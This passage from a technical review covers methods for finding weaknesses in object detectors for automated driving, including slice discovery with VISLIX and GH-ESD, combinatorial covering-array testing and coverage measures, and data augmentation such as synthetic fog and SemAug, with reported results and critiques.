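Some of VISLIX's explanations were wrong. For one group of errors, it reported that the dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog, or that a towel or pillow had hidden the rest. Most of the explanations for individual images were sound and mentioned both the partial detection and the pillows, but GPT-3.5 apparently connected the two incorrectly when it summarized them.

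Small objects caused a different problem. VISLIX attributed one group of the chair detector's errors to confusion with fabric, spheres, reflective surfaces and wigs, when the detections were simply tiny. The team added each detection's relative size to the prompt, but the language model often still described a tiny detection as a large part of the image. Newer language models may well make fewer such mistakes, but the weakness matters for driving because a pedestrian far down a fast road is also small in the image.

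### Retraining the person detector

Three of the experts chose eight slices where the person detector performed poorly, including people with horses, on boats and inside vehicles. Yan and colleagues then looked for similar images in the training data in two ways, by their embeddings and by how well CLIP matched them to the text description of the slice. They repeated these images to give them more weight and trained the detector for one more pass through the data.

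| Data for the extra training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| Images with similar embeddings | 0.788 |
| Images that match the descriptions | 0.785 |
| Original training data | 0.727 |

An extra training pass on the targeted images raised the score by about 0.03, while one on the original data lowered it by almost as much. The extra pass alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, which supports the choice of images. But the drop shows that one pass can shift the score considerably in either direction, so a single run per condition would be weak evidence. As in the traffic-light study, the team apparently found the weaknesses and measured the improvement on the same images, and did not compare the targeted images with a random selection of training images.

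Yan and colleagues compared VISLIX with ConceptSlicer on the car detector. ConceptSlicer returned nine slices. After the team removed inconsistent slices and merged overlapping ones, three remained: aeroplanes, buses and motorcycles. VISLIX found all three. It also found overlapping cars, exhibitions and open bonnets, for which ConceptSlicer had no concepts, and separated some cases that ConceptSlicer combined, such as airport runways and race tracks.

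The comparison shows what a fixed list of concepts can miss, but the count of 13 against three is less informative, because the team doesn't describe pruning the 13 VISLIX slices in the same way and nobody knows how many real weaknesses the detector had.

### When and where a detector fails

PASCAL's photographs are unrelated to each other, whereas a car records a continuous drive. *When, Where and How does it fail?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for recordings of continuous drives. One part displays the features inside the detector's network as density maps, and another shows the vehicle's state over time, its path and the surrounding scene. Lee and Wittenburg had already worked on displays of detector performance in driving video in *Space-Time Slicing* (2019).

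Such a display can help an analyst tell isolated misses from a run of misses of the same pedestrian, a difference that a list of separate images would hide. Wang and colleagues evaluated the system in case studies with real driving data and in interviews with experts, who found it effective.

### Whether people interpret slices correctly

In these systems, an analyst usually has to decide what the images in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people get this right. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, to report which objects a photograph contains, without drawing boxes around them. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of images in which the network tended to miss an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, they made another 20 groups from random misses.

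Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and, for each one, described the kind of image the network had trouble with. The researchers collected up to 40 images matching each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

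| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen misses. Slices that looked consistent were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed images matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

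Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group. Suppose the test set contains 200 trains at night and the network recognises 180 of them. An algorithm that groups similar errors may put most of the 20 missed trains into one slice. The slice looks consistent, so the analyst concludes that the network fails on trains at night, although it recognises 90% of them. VISLIX also builds its slices from errors, so its users face the same risk. To guard against it, Johnson and colleagues propose that tools also show images that contradict the user's hypothesis.

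The participants were students, not safety engineers, and the network was much simpler than a modern detector. Experts who know the data well might do better, but their descriptions would still need the same check.

### Starting with a hypothesis

Several new methods still deal with classifiers. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups the errors of models that predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines medical images with reports and other information. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), developed at Apple, is specifically for detection and segmentation. It starts with a description of a group of images and then tests that description.

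A language model proposes potentially difficult situations, such as a bicycle at night, and derives others from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores how well the description fits each detection or error, from 0 to 1, based on the relative strength of "yes" and "no" as answers. If the description captures a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. The method also includes correct detections, which avoids the problem with VISLIX's search for snow.

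To find such a trend, the software sorts the cases by score, measures the slope over short stretches of the list and takes the steepest. Picking the steepest of many slopes can produce false alarms, as testing many slices can. The team therefore also tried a rank correlation corrected for multiple tests, which performed about as well.

They created a benchmark from more than 12,000 public images. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 kinds of detection failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. Annotators then marked the matching errors. For each kind of failure, the team checked each method's ten highest-ranked cases. On average, 73% were correct for the new method and 63% for HiBug2, the best earlier method, which searches combinations of tags. The new method produced 102 slices, few enough for an analyst to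 realistically read, while HiBug2 produced 3,666.

Zhang and colleagues then used one discovered weakness, bicycles partly hidden by people, to retrain a detector. Ordinary further training on all bicycle images raised mean average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100. Giving more weight to images that matched the description raised it to 33.6. They averaged the results over three runs, and the comparison with ordinary training makes this better evidence than VISLIX's result for people.

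### Weaknesses that a search misses

All these methods rely on labels to identify errors, so they miss a person whom both the annotator and the detector overlook. They also cannot find failures in conditions that the data do not include, and they can miss failures that occur rarely in the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could not confirm a weakness for cars largely hidden by trees because the test set contained too few examples. HDBSCAN treats isolated errors as noise, SliceLine penalises small slices, and Slice Finder requires statistical significance. These rules prevent false alarms, but they can also exclude a rare and dangerous failure.

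Interviews cannot show how many weaknesses a search has missed, because the people interviewed can judge only what they saw. The experts who tried VISLIX praised its clusters and found it easy to use, which is good evidence that it helps with their work. But one of them noticed a dense area on the map that the algorithm had not marked as a slice, and it contained many errors involving people and horses. This shows that the map is useful and that the automatic list of slices was incomplete.

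Researchers can measure completeness only if they know the weaknesses beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found that their method's descriptions covered 90% of the failures in their benchmark, compared with 71% for HiBug2. However, they had replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers, so the benchmark contained only failures that the three researchers had defined. Gannamaneni and colleagues could measure completeness in their artificial table because they had planted the weaknesses themselves. Johnson and colleagues avoided planted errors because they wanted to study natural ones, which nobody has fully listed.

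## Combinatorial testing of scene attributes and image changes

A search for weak slices is limited to the images that engineers already have. In combinatorial testing, engineers use the list of attributes to decide which images a test set needs, then record, generate or select them. Unless the list is very short, they cannot test every combination of values across all the attributes, so they cover smaller combinations, such as all those for each pair or triple of attributes.

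### How a few images cover every pair

Three attributes with two values each, such as time of day, coat colour and road surface, have eight full combinations. Four suitably chosen images can cover all 12 pairs of values from different attributes.

| Image | Time | Coat | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | night | dark | dry |
| 2 | night | light | wet |
| 3 | day | dark | wet |
| 4 | day | light | dry |

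Each image covers three pairs, and no pair appears twice. As in the earlier example, no image shows a dark coat on a wet road at night.

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Its strength, t, is the number of attributes in each combination, here 2. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

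CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| ÷ |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of values for any t attributes, and Dₜ is the set of those that appear in D. The first three images in the table have a two-way coverage of 9/12, or 75%. All four reach 100%, but their three-way coverage is only 4/8.

The saving grows with the number of attributes, because an image with ten attributes covers 45 pairs and an image with 20 covers 190. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) cites a well-known bound on the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t of k attributes. If each attribute has v values, the number of tests grows no faster than (t − 1) · vᵗ · log k. Going from 20 attributes to 40 raises this bound by less than a quarter, while going from pairs to triples, with ten values per attribute, raises it twentyfold.

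Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give an example with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10²⁰ possible combinations. One tool covers every pair of values with 180 tests, but covering every combination of four values would take perhaps 20,000.

### A child crossing the road

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method at Bosch to road scenes. In their main example, from the Euro NCAP crash-safety programme, a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car at an intersection with traffic lights. A domain expert described the scene with ten attributes.

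| Attribute | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 |
| Haze or fog | 2 |
| Street condition | 5 |
| Sky | 3 |
| Rain | 2 |
| Reflection on the road | 2 |
| Shadow on the road | 2 |
| Adult or child | 2 |
| Pedestrian, jogger or cyclist | 3 |
| Contrast with the background | 2 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 11,520 states. The team added one constraint, that a wet or icy street always reflects, which removes 2,304 states and leaves 9,216. The ten attributes have only 323 pairs of values, and the constraint rules out two of them (wet without reflection and icy without reflection), leaving 321.

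PICT, an open-source test generator, covered all 321 pairs with 21 tests, about 0.2% of the states. At least 20 tests were needed, because street condition and time of day have 5 × 4 = 20 combinations and each image can show only one. The next table shows how the numbers grow with t.

| t | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
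| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Each test is only a description, such as "day, no fog, dry street, cloudy, no rain, no reflection, shadow on the road, child, walking, high contrast". Somebody then has to render the scene in a simulator or photograph one like it. Some constraints are missing, so the 321 pairs still include combinations such as rain on a dry street. If the engineers decide that a test is impossible and drop it, they also lose the other 44 pairs it was meant to cover.

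Gladisch and colleagues compared the 21 tests with random selection, repeating each draw 100 times. Random samples of 21 missed about 28 pairs, samples of 50 missed about three, and samples of 100 usually covered every pair. Random samples of images from real driving would miss more, because the experiment gave every value of an attribute the same chance, while some values are rare on the road. If one road image in 2,000 shows an icy street at night, an engineer needs about 6,000 independent images for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

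### Adding an attribute later

Engineers add tests as they learn what matters, and PICT can take existing tests into account. The team already had eight scenarios for the crossing, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs. PICT added 15, for a total of 23, only two more than if it had started from scratch.

A larger example described road layouts and lane markings with 15 attributes, which have about 1.8 trillion possible states. PICT covered the 6,604 pairs of attribute values with 420 tests. The team then added road friction, with four values from very low to high. This quadrupled the number of states, but a new test set still had 420 tests, because friction can vary across the tests that the other attributes already require.

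Reusing the old tests was harder. They all implicitly assumed normal friction, so PICT had to generate 63 additional tests for the other three values. When the team instead gave the 420 old tests random friction values, it usually needed no additional tests in ten attempts, and never more than one. It therefore helps to vary more attributes than the current list requires, provided that someone can later determine each image's values.

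### Pair coverage of Cityscapes and the Audi dataset

Gladisch and colleagues also measured the coverage of two public driving datasets. Neither came with detailed descriptions of weather or pedestrians, so the team used the segmentation labels instead. Each class became a yes-or-no attribute, marked "yes" if the class filled at least about 50 pixels.

| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Pairs | Pair coverage |
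|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| Audi | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

PICT calculated that 13 images could cover every pair in the Cityscapes list, but more than 2,000 real images did not. Much of the gap comes from three labels that never change in the training set: "ego vehicle" (the recording car itself), "out of ROI" (outside the region of interest) and "license plate". When a label is constant, two of its four possible combinations with each other label never appear. The three labels account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98%. To close the gap completely, engineers would need pictures without the recording car in view, which would do little to test a detector.

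The same calculation gives about 90% for the validation set, and some of its gaps are real. The set has no tunnels, so developers who use it to choose between models learn nothing about how they perform in tunnels. In the Audi dataset, every label appears at least once, and the labels with the most missing combinations include speed bumps and dirt from rain.

Pair coverage also captures little about how objects appear together. One image with a pedestrian on the pavement and a van across the street covers the pair "pedestrian and van", as does one in which the van hides half the pedestrian.

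Gladisch and colleagues measured only coverage. They did not report running a detector on any of the test sets, so they cannot show that 21 tests with full pair coverage expose more weaknesses than 21 random ones. Full pair coverage would have that advantage only if failures depend on few attributes at a time.

### Why few conditions are often enough in software

Evidence for this assumption comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is set to "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two, and any pairwise test set that includes those values will expose the fault.

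One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among the 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) concluded that tests of all four-way combinations would detect more than 95% of the errors in this browser and server software.

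Testing pairs alone is less reliable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, pairwise testing detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the faults in the engine and interfaces.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo conclude that if every fault is triggered by n or fewer conditions, testing all n-way combinations is as effective as exhaustive testing. They caution that testers can't know n in advance, and that the argument holds only for inputs with a few discrete values and for software that does not depend on complicated sequences of events. For continuous inputs, testers have to divide the range into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. An object detector for street scenes violates all of these assumptions to some degree.

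Failures also arise differently in conventional programs and neural networks. A programmer's mistake is often in a branch that runs only when two or three conditions hold. A network adds up evidence from the whole image, so small difficulties can accumulate. Suppose a person gets a confidence score of 0.95 in good conditions, and darkness, a dark coat, rain and a parked car hiding the legs each lower it by 0.12. Any three leave a score of 0.59, above a cut-off of 0.5. All four leave 0.47, and the detector misses the person. The failure needs all four conditions even though none of them increases the effect of another. Five tests can cover every pair of these conditions without including the combination of all four.

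*Autonomous Systems*, a page that the US standards institute NIST updated in June 2026, nevertheless applies the limit of six factors to automated vehicles and recommends covering all five-way to seven-way combinations. It gives the example of a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Pairwise tests could have included that combination only by chance. For the ten attributes of the pedestrian example, NIST's recommendation means 544 to 2,484 tests, which is manageable in a simulator but would be a lot of scenes to photograph.

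The page also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way tests found every listed type of fault in driving systems, while random and search-based tests did not in every experiment. This result is encouraging for testing automated driving functions in simulation, but it is weaker evidence about a network's perception of individual images.

### Networks under combined image changes

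Most experiments on learned models combine changes to an existing image, such as blur and brightness, rather than scene attributes. These experiments are much easier to run because software can apply any combination of changes to one picture.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. They changed the images in seven ways, including blur, rotation and contrast, with ten settings for each. For each of 19 starting images, they first removed every setting that on its own moved any network's prediction by more than 2.5 degrees, then built two-way test sets from the remaining settings.

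These changes were harmless individually, but combining them still moved some predictions too far. For one image, the remaining settings gave 121 tests, of which a network called Autumn failed 29 and another called Chauffeur failed 95. With a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, the third network, Rambo, passed every test for eight of the 19 images.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues take the results as initial support for the idea that few changes trigger each failure, but the experiment cannot settle this. Each test sets all seven kinds of change at once, so a failure may depend on more than two of them. The researchers did not try to find the smallest combination that fails, or compare pairs with triples. Three changes that each move the steering angle by one degree in the same direction can also add up to exceed the tolerance. The correct angle is uncertain too, since a driver might reasonably steer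 differently in a rotated or shifted picture.

Wan and Wang (2026) provide a more direct test in *M3-Test*, though for models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors, and ran all 400 combinations. Because they had every result, they could calculate what any smaller test set would have missed.

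They started with questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For two recent Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes, even though fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed. When they repeated the failing tests, about 90% failed again, so chance explains few of the failures.

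The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each strategy found with 25 tests per question.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise selection did better than random selection but worse than trying the strongest changes first. Wan and Wang tried 64 covering arrays, and even the best did worse than the strongest-first rule. They explain that the failures occur at particular settings of all four factors, which are the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change.

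The result also depends on how the tester defines the attributes. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of a change as separate attributes, so 25 tests can cover all pairs. If the picture change were one attribute and the text change another, each with 20 values, pairwise coverage would require all 400 combinations and would find every failure. An engineer can therefore reach "full pairwise coverage" with fewer tests by splitting attributes, so it is not a fixed standard.

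Testers can also apply covering arrays to things other than scene attributes. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that covers combinations of neuron activations and another that covers combinations of labels in images with several objects. NIST considers it far from clear that neuron coverage has much to do with safety.

In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) divided each latent dimension of an image generator into 20 intervals, covered every combination of three intervals, and turned each test into a picture. For handwritten digits, this took 14,658 tests. They then restricted the tests to rare regions of the latent space, which contain unusual pictures. The number of tests rose by only 9%, but failures rose from 768 to 3,145. Failures also increased on three other datasets, but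 not on driving images.

The method doesn't need a list of attributes, but it counts a failure whenever two networks trained on the same data disagree, so it misses cases where both make the same mistake. For the driving images, it also ignored differences unless the networks steered in opposite directions.

### Predicting large combinations from small ones

If some failures occur only when more than two changes are combined, an engineer can raise t and run more tests, or try to predict the additional results. The system in *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs every test with one or two changes and predicts the outcomes for three or four.

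Each kind of change has levels from 0 (none) to 5. The robustness score for a combination of levels is the share of images that the model still gets right. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for one level of zoom, 0.8 for one level of contrast and 0.7 for one level of blur. If the three changes act independently, their combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The two-change tests can check this assumption, under which zoom and contrast together should score 0.72. If they score 0.55, the changes reinforce each other, and multiplying the single scores overestimates robustness.

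TestifAI trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the measured outcomes instead of relying on multiplication, because many changes affect each other. With three kinds of change, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. The system measures 91 of them (the unchanged images, 15 single changes and 75 pairs) and predicts the other 125. It can also stop a test early once the score has settled.

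Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks and compared the predictions with a full set of measurements. One task used YOLOv11, a widely used object detector, on 1,000 driving images with changes in position, scale, contrast and brightness. They report an aggregate error below 7% across the tasks. The hardest case was the 27 combinations with all three changes at level 3 or above. The system had measured none of these, and its largest error on them was 0.109. The method cut the detector runs needed for the driving images from 216,000 to 58,000.

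This is good evidence that average performance under several changes can be predicted from tests of smaller combinations. Choosing which tests to measure by size, starting with single changes, also gave better predictions than choosing the same number at random. But an error of several percentage points is far too large to support a claim about rare failures. A detector with a predicted score of 0.80 might score 0.75, which matters little when looking for weak regions but a great deal in a safety calculation.

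The averages also don't show which images fail. In Wan and Wang's results, only a tiny share of combinations failed, but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions. A prediction could match the average almost exactly without showing that the detector misses a particular pedestrian when blur and low contrast occur together.

Some combined changes are also unrealistic. Arif and colleagues measured how far the altered pictures departed from the originals and found that severity alone was a poor guide. Of two driving images with the same total severity, one looked usable and the other probably did not. Users can exclude combinations above a chosen limit, but someone has to look at pictures to set that limit. Arif and colleagues also warn that TestifAI can be wrong when three changes together have an effect that no pair reveals, and suggest measuring some three-change combinations.

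### Comparing training and deployment data

Engineers can also use combinations to compare two datasets, for example the images that trained a detector and those from a city where it will operate. Cody and colleagues use a measure called set difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| ÷ |Tₜ|

Here Tₜ and Sₜ are the t-way combinations in the datasets T and S, and Tₜ \ Sₜ contains those that appear in T but not in S. Suppose the training images contain 300 pairs of attribute values and the new city's images contain 200, ten of which are not in the training images. Then 10/200, or 5%, of the city's pairs are missing from the training images, and 110/300, or 37%, of the training pairs are missing from the city's images. The detector may not have learned the conditions in the 5%, while the 37% mostly means that some of the training was unnecessary for this city.

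*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an example with aerial images of planes. A model trained on images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern data covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern data did of the northern pairs. This difference is in the expected direction, but two regions are too few to show that this coverage measure predicts such drops in general.

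Cody and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and which of 25 regions of a latent space the image falls into. They then separated the rotated images whose pairs of attribute values had all appeared in the training data from those with at least one new pair.

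| Rotation | Accuracy, familiar pairs only | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with new pairs are clearly harder for the network, but it can also fail often on images with only familiar pairs. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained only familiar pairs, and the network got most of these wrong.

The measure for the whole dataset is even less reliable here. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. When the team left out the latent region, the only attribute that depends much on rotation, the relationship between coverage and errors disappeared. A coverage difference is therefore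 informative only if the list of attributes includes one related to what changed.

The same team used coverage to choose training data. A network trained on digits at three angles (0, 15 and 30 degrees) did better on digits rotated by 30 to 60 degrees than one trained only on 15 degrees, and far fewer test images had pairs missing from its training data. But the three-angle network also had other advantages, since it was trained on 12,000 images instead of 9,000 and some of them showed digits at 30 degrees.

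Using coverage to decide which new images to label gave mixed results. Cody and colleagues adapted the network to steeper rotations with a random sample of images. Adding 50 or 100 images with new pairs then lowered accuracy, but accuracy improved when they instead added images, including ordinary ones, from the regions of the latent space where new pairs occurred. They suspect that a few isolated, unusual examples distort what the network learns. Lanus and Freeman, however, cite a study in which a small number of images chosen to supply missing combinations worked better than the same number chosen at random. Engineers who find a gap should probably fill it with a varied group of images, not just one for each missing pair.

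### Checking which attributes matter

Irrelevant attributes in the list produce gaps that nobody needs to fill, and the list can look complete even when relevant attributes are missing. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to test which attributes are relevant. For each combination of values, engineers train a new model on data that leave it out, keeping the amount of data and everything else the same. They then compare the model's results on test images with and without that combination. If the results differ significantly, the combination matters.

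In satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape type and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the maximum camera angle affected neither. A measured effect is a much better reason to keep an attribute than an expert's guess, but measuring it requires a separate training run for every combination tested. The method also works only for attributes that someone has already thought of and labelled.

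### How many images each combination needs

A combination of attribute values counts as covered once it appears in one image. In conventional software, one test per combination is often reasonable, because the same input gives the same result and the tester assumes that similar inputs behave alike. But a detector may find a person in one image and miss them in another with the same attribute values. Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for learned models. Gladisch and colleagues note that a single variation in the scene may require many images, especially for training.

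If a detector misses a share p of the people in some combination, the chance that n independent images include at least one miss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one image and a miss rate of 20%, the weakness goes unnoticed four times out of five. The table shows how many images give a 95% chance of at least one miss, and what the pedestrian example would require if engineers created that many images for every test.

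| Miss rate in the combination | Images per combination | Total for 21 pairwise tests | Total for 73 three-way tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 294 | 1,022 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,239 | 4,307 |
| 1% | 299 | 6,279 | 21,827 |

Some pairs need fewer repeats, since the 21 tests contain 945 pairs in total, an average of nearly three for each of the 321 distinct pairs. But each combination of street condition and time of day occurs only about once, so it needs almost the full number of repeats. The images also have to be independent, because fourteen consecutive frames of one child provide little more information than the first frame alone.

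These totals are still small compared with full coverage of the space, which would take more than half a million images at 59 for each of the 9,216 states. Combinatorial testing therefore requires far fewer images even with repetition, but a test set of 21 images is only a plan for collecting the data that a finished test would need.

*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies covering arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times. Fourteen copies of the 21 pairwise tests meet this condition for λ = 14. Engineers can do better with 14 different sets of 21 pairwise tests, which also meet the condition and include many more triples in the same total number of tests.

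Dola and colleagues do something similar by rearranging the columns of their array, which gives new tests with the same coverage. On handwritten digits, the first round covered every three-way combination and found 671 failures, but a second round raised the total to 1,339, so full coverage had not exposed every failure. Many of the new failures may be of the same kinds as the earlier ones, since the team counted failing images and not distinct causes.

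Repetition also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. One failing pedestrian image contains 45 pairs, and the cause might be any of them, a triple, or something outside the list. In ordinary software, a tester can rule out every pair that also appears in a passing test. But a detector that misses 20% of people in some condition will pass most tests that include it, so one pass doesn't rule that condition out, and engineers have to compare miss rates across many images. Lanus and Freeman point to test designs that separate combinations which otherwise always appear together, but as of May 2025 they knew of no one who had applied these designs to AI systems. They also note that the early coverage measures record only whether a combination is present, although how often it occurs affects what a network learns. Researchers have begun to develop measures that count frequencies too.

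## Data augmentation for training and for testing

A covering array may require an image of a child on an icy street at night, but a recording vehicle may never encounter that scene. Data augmentation can supply such images, but engineers need different ones for training and for testing. A detector trained on one program's artificial fog will usually do well on more fog from the same program, even if it has become no better in real fog.

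### The training objective

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the detector's boxes and classes are from the correct ones. With augmentation, the loss is averaged over the images and over random transformations of each image:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ E_{t∼T} [ L(f_θ(t(xᵢ)), t′(yᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is one of n images, yᵢ is its set of labelled boxes, f_θ is the detector and L is the loss. T is a collection of transformations with a probability for each, and E is the average over random draws from T. Software cannot try every transformation, so it draws a new one each time it feeds an image to the network. After 100 passes through the data, the network has trained on 100 versions of each image.

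Here t′ is the change to the labels that corresponds to the change t to the image. The objective requires t′(yᵢ) to be the correct answer for t(xᵢ). If it is not, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

A horizontal flip meets the condition with simple arithmetic. In an image W pixels wide, a box of width w runs from x to x + w. The flip turns the box's right edge into its new left edge, at W − x − w. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box that runs from 100 to 150 moves to 490 to 540. If a programmer forgets to subtract w, the box runs from 540 to 590 and misses the object.

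A colour shift leaves every bounding box in place but can make an object's class label wrong. Rotating all hues by 120 degrees on the colour wheel turns a red traffic light green. If the label is still "red", the network learns to report a green light as red. The label "pedestrian" stays correct under the same shift, so engineers have to check each transformation against each class. Even a horizontal flip can make a label wrong, because it turns a left arrow on a traffic light into a right arrow.

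For some transformations, the original box is not enough to determine the new label. Suppose a box of 50 by 100 pixels surrounds a person, and software rotates the image by 10 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated box measures about 67 by 107 pixels, which is 43% larger in area. The person probably doesn't reach the corners of the original box, so the correct new box is smaller, but calculating it requires the person's outline. Motion blur smears an object over several positions, and *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that researchers have to decide how the labels should change.

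### Geometric and colour changes

Most training software flips, crops and resizes images by default, and often varies their brightness and contrast. These changes are meant to help detectors generalise across position, size and exposure. If most pedestrians in the training set walk on the right-hand pavement, the mirrored copies show them on the left.

Augmented copies of an image still show the same people in the same clothes and poses. A darkened daytime photograph is also a poor substitute for a night scene, which has headlights, glare and far more sensor noise.

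### Simulated weather and sensor noise

Random noise and blur imitate a poor sensor or lens and target a lack of robustness to small changes. Simulated weather targets conditions missing from the data.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, generate fog with an optical formula called Koschmieder's law:

I = k · J + (1 − k) · A, where k = e^(−βd)

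J is the colour of a pixel in clear weather, I is its colour in fog, A is the colour of the fog and d is the distance to the object. The fog's density β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02, so a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. The Clear2Fog program estimates the distance of every pixel with a neural network. It also keeps the fog grey, whereas older programs often gave it a blue or green tint, and keeps its brightness within a range measured in real foggy images.

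The fog simulation keeps the traffic of a clear day, although real fog usually means fewer cars and pedestrians. It also keeps hard shadows, which real fog softens.

Clear2Fog also leaves the boxes unchanged, which can break the label condition. Some of the training scenes have a visibility of 50 metres. In those scenes, a pedestrian 75 metres away keeps about 1% of their contrast, but the label still marks them as an object the network should detect.

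### Mixing images

Mixup blends two training images and their labels. Cutout blanks a random rectangle, and CutMix fills the rectangle with a patch from another image. These methods discourage a network from relying on a few details. If the rectangle hides a pedestrian's legs, the network has to recognise the pedestrian from the head and shoulders.

In detection, the rectangle can also hide a small object completely while the object's bounding box stays in the labels. Mixing images adds no new kinds of object or weather, and the mixed images do not look like anything a camera would record.

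### Pasting objects where they belong

Pasting cut-out objects into other images targets classes with too few examples. Heisler, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang (2022), in *SemAug*, choose the object and its place by comparing words:

1. Cut objects out of the training photographs with a segmentation model and store them under their class names.
2. Compare the names of the objects in a new image with the stored names. Each name has a word vector, a list of 300 numbers learned from a large body of text, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
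3. From the three best matches, choose the class that has appeared least often so far in this pass through the data.
4. Scale a random cut-out of that class to between 5% and 40% of the image's width and paste it near a corner of the object it matches.
5. Add its box, and correct the boxes of any objects that it covers.

A field with elephants might gain a giraffe, for example, but not a traffic light. Similarity is measured as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a·b ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖), so the extra computation is negligible.

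The table compares augmentation methods for the detector Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL photographs.

| Augmentation | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.6 |
| Mixup | 73.9 |
| Cutout | 75.0 |
| CutMix | 76.7 |
| Random objects in random places | 75.9 |
| Objects that often appear together in the dataset | 79.3 |
| SemAug | 80.7 |

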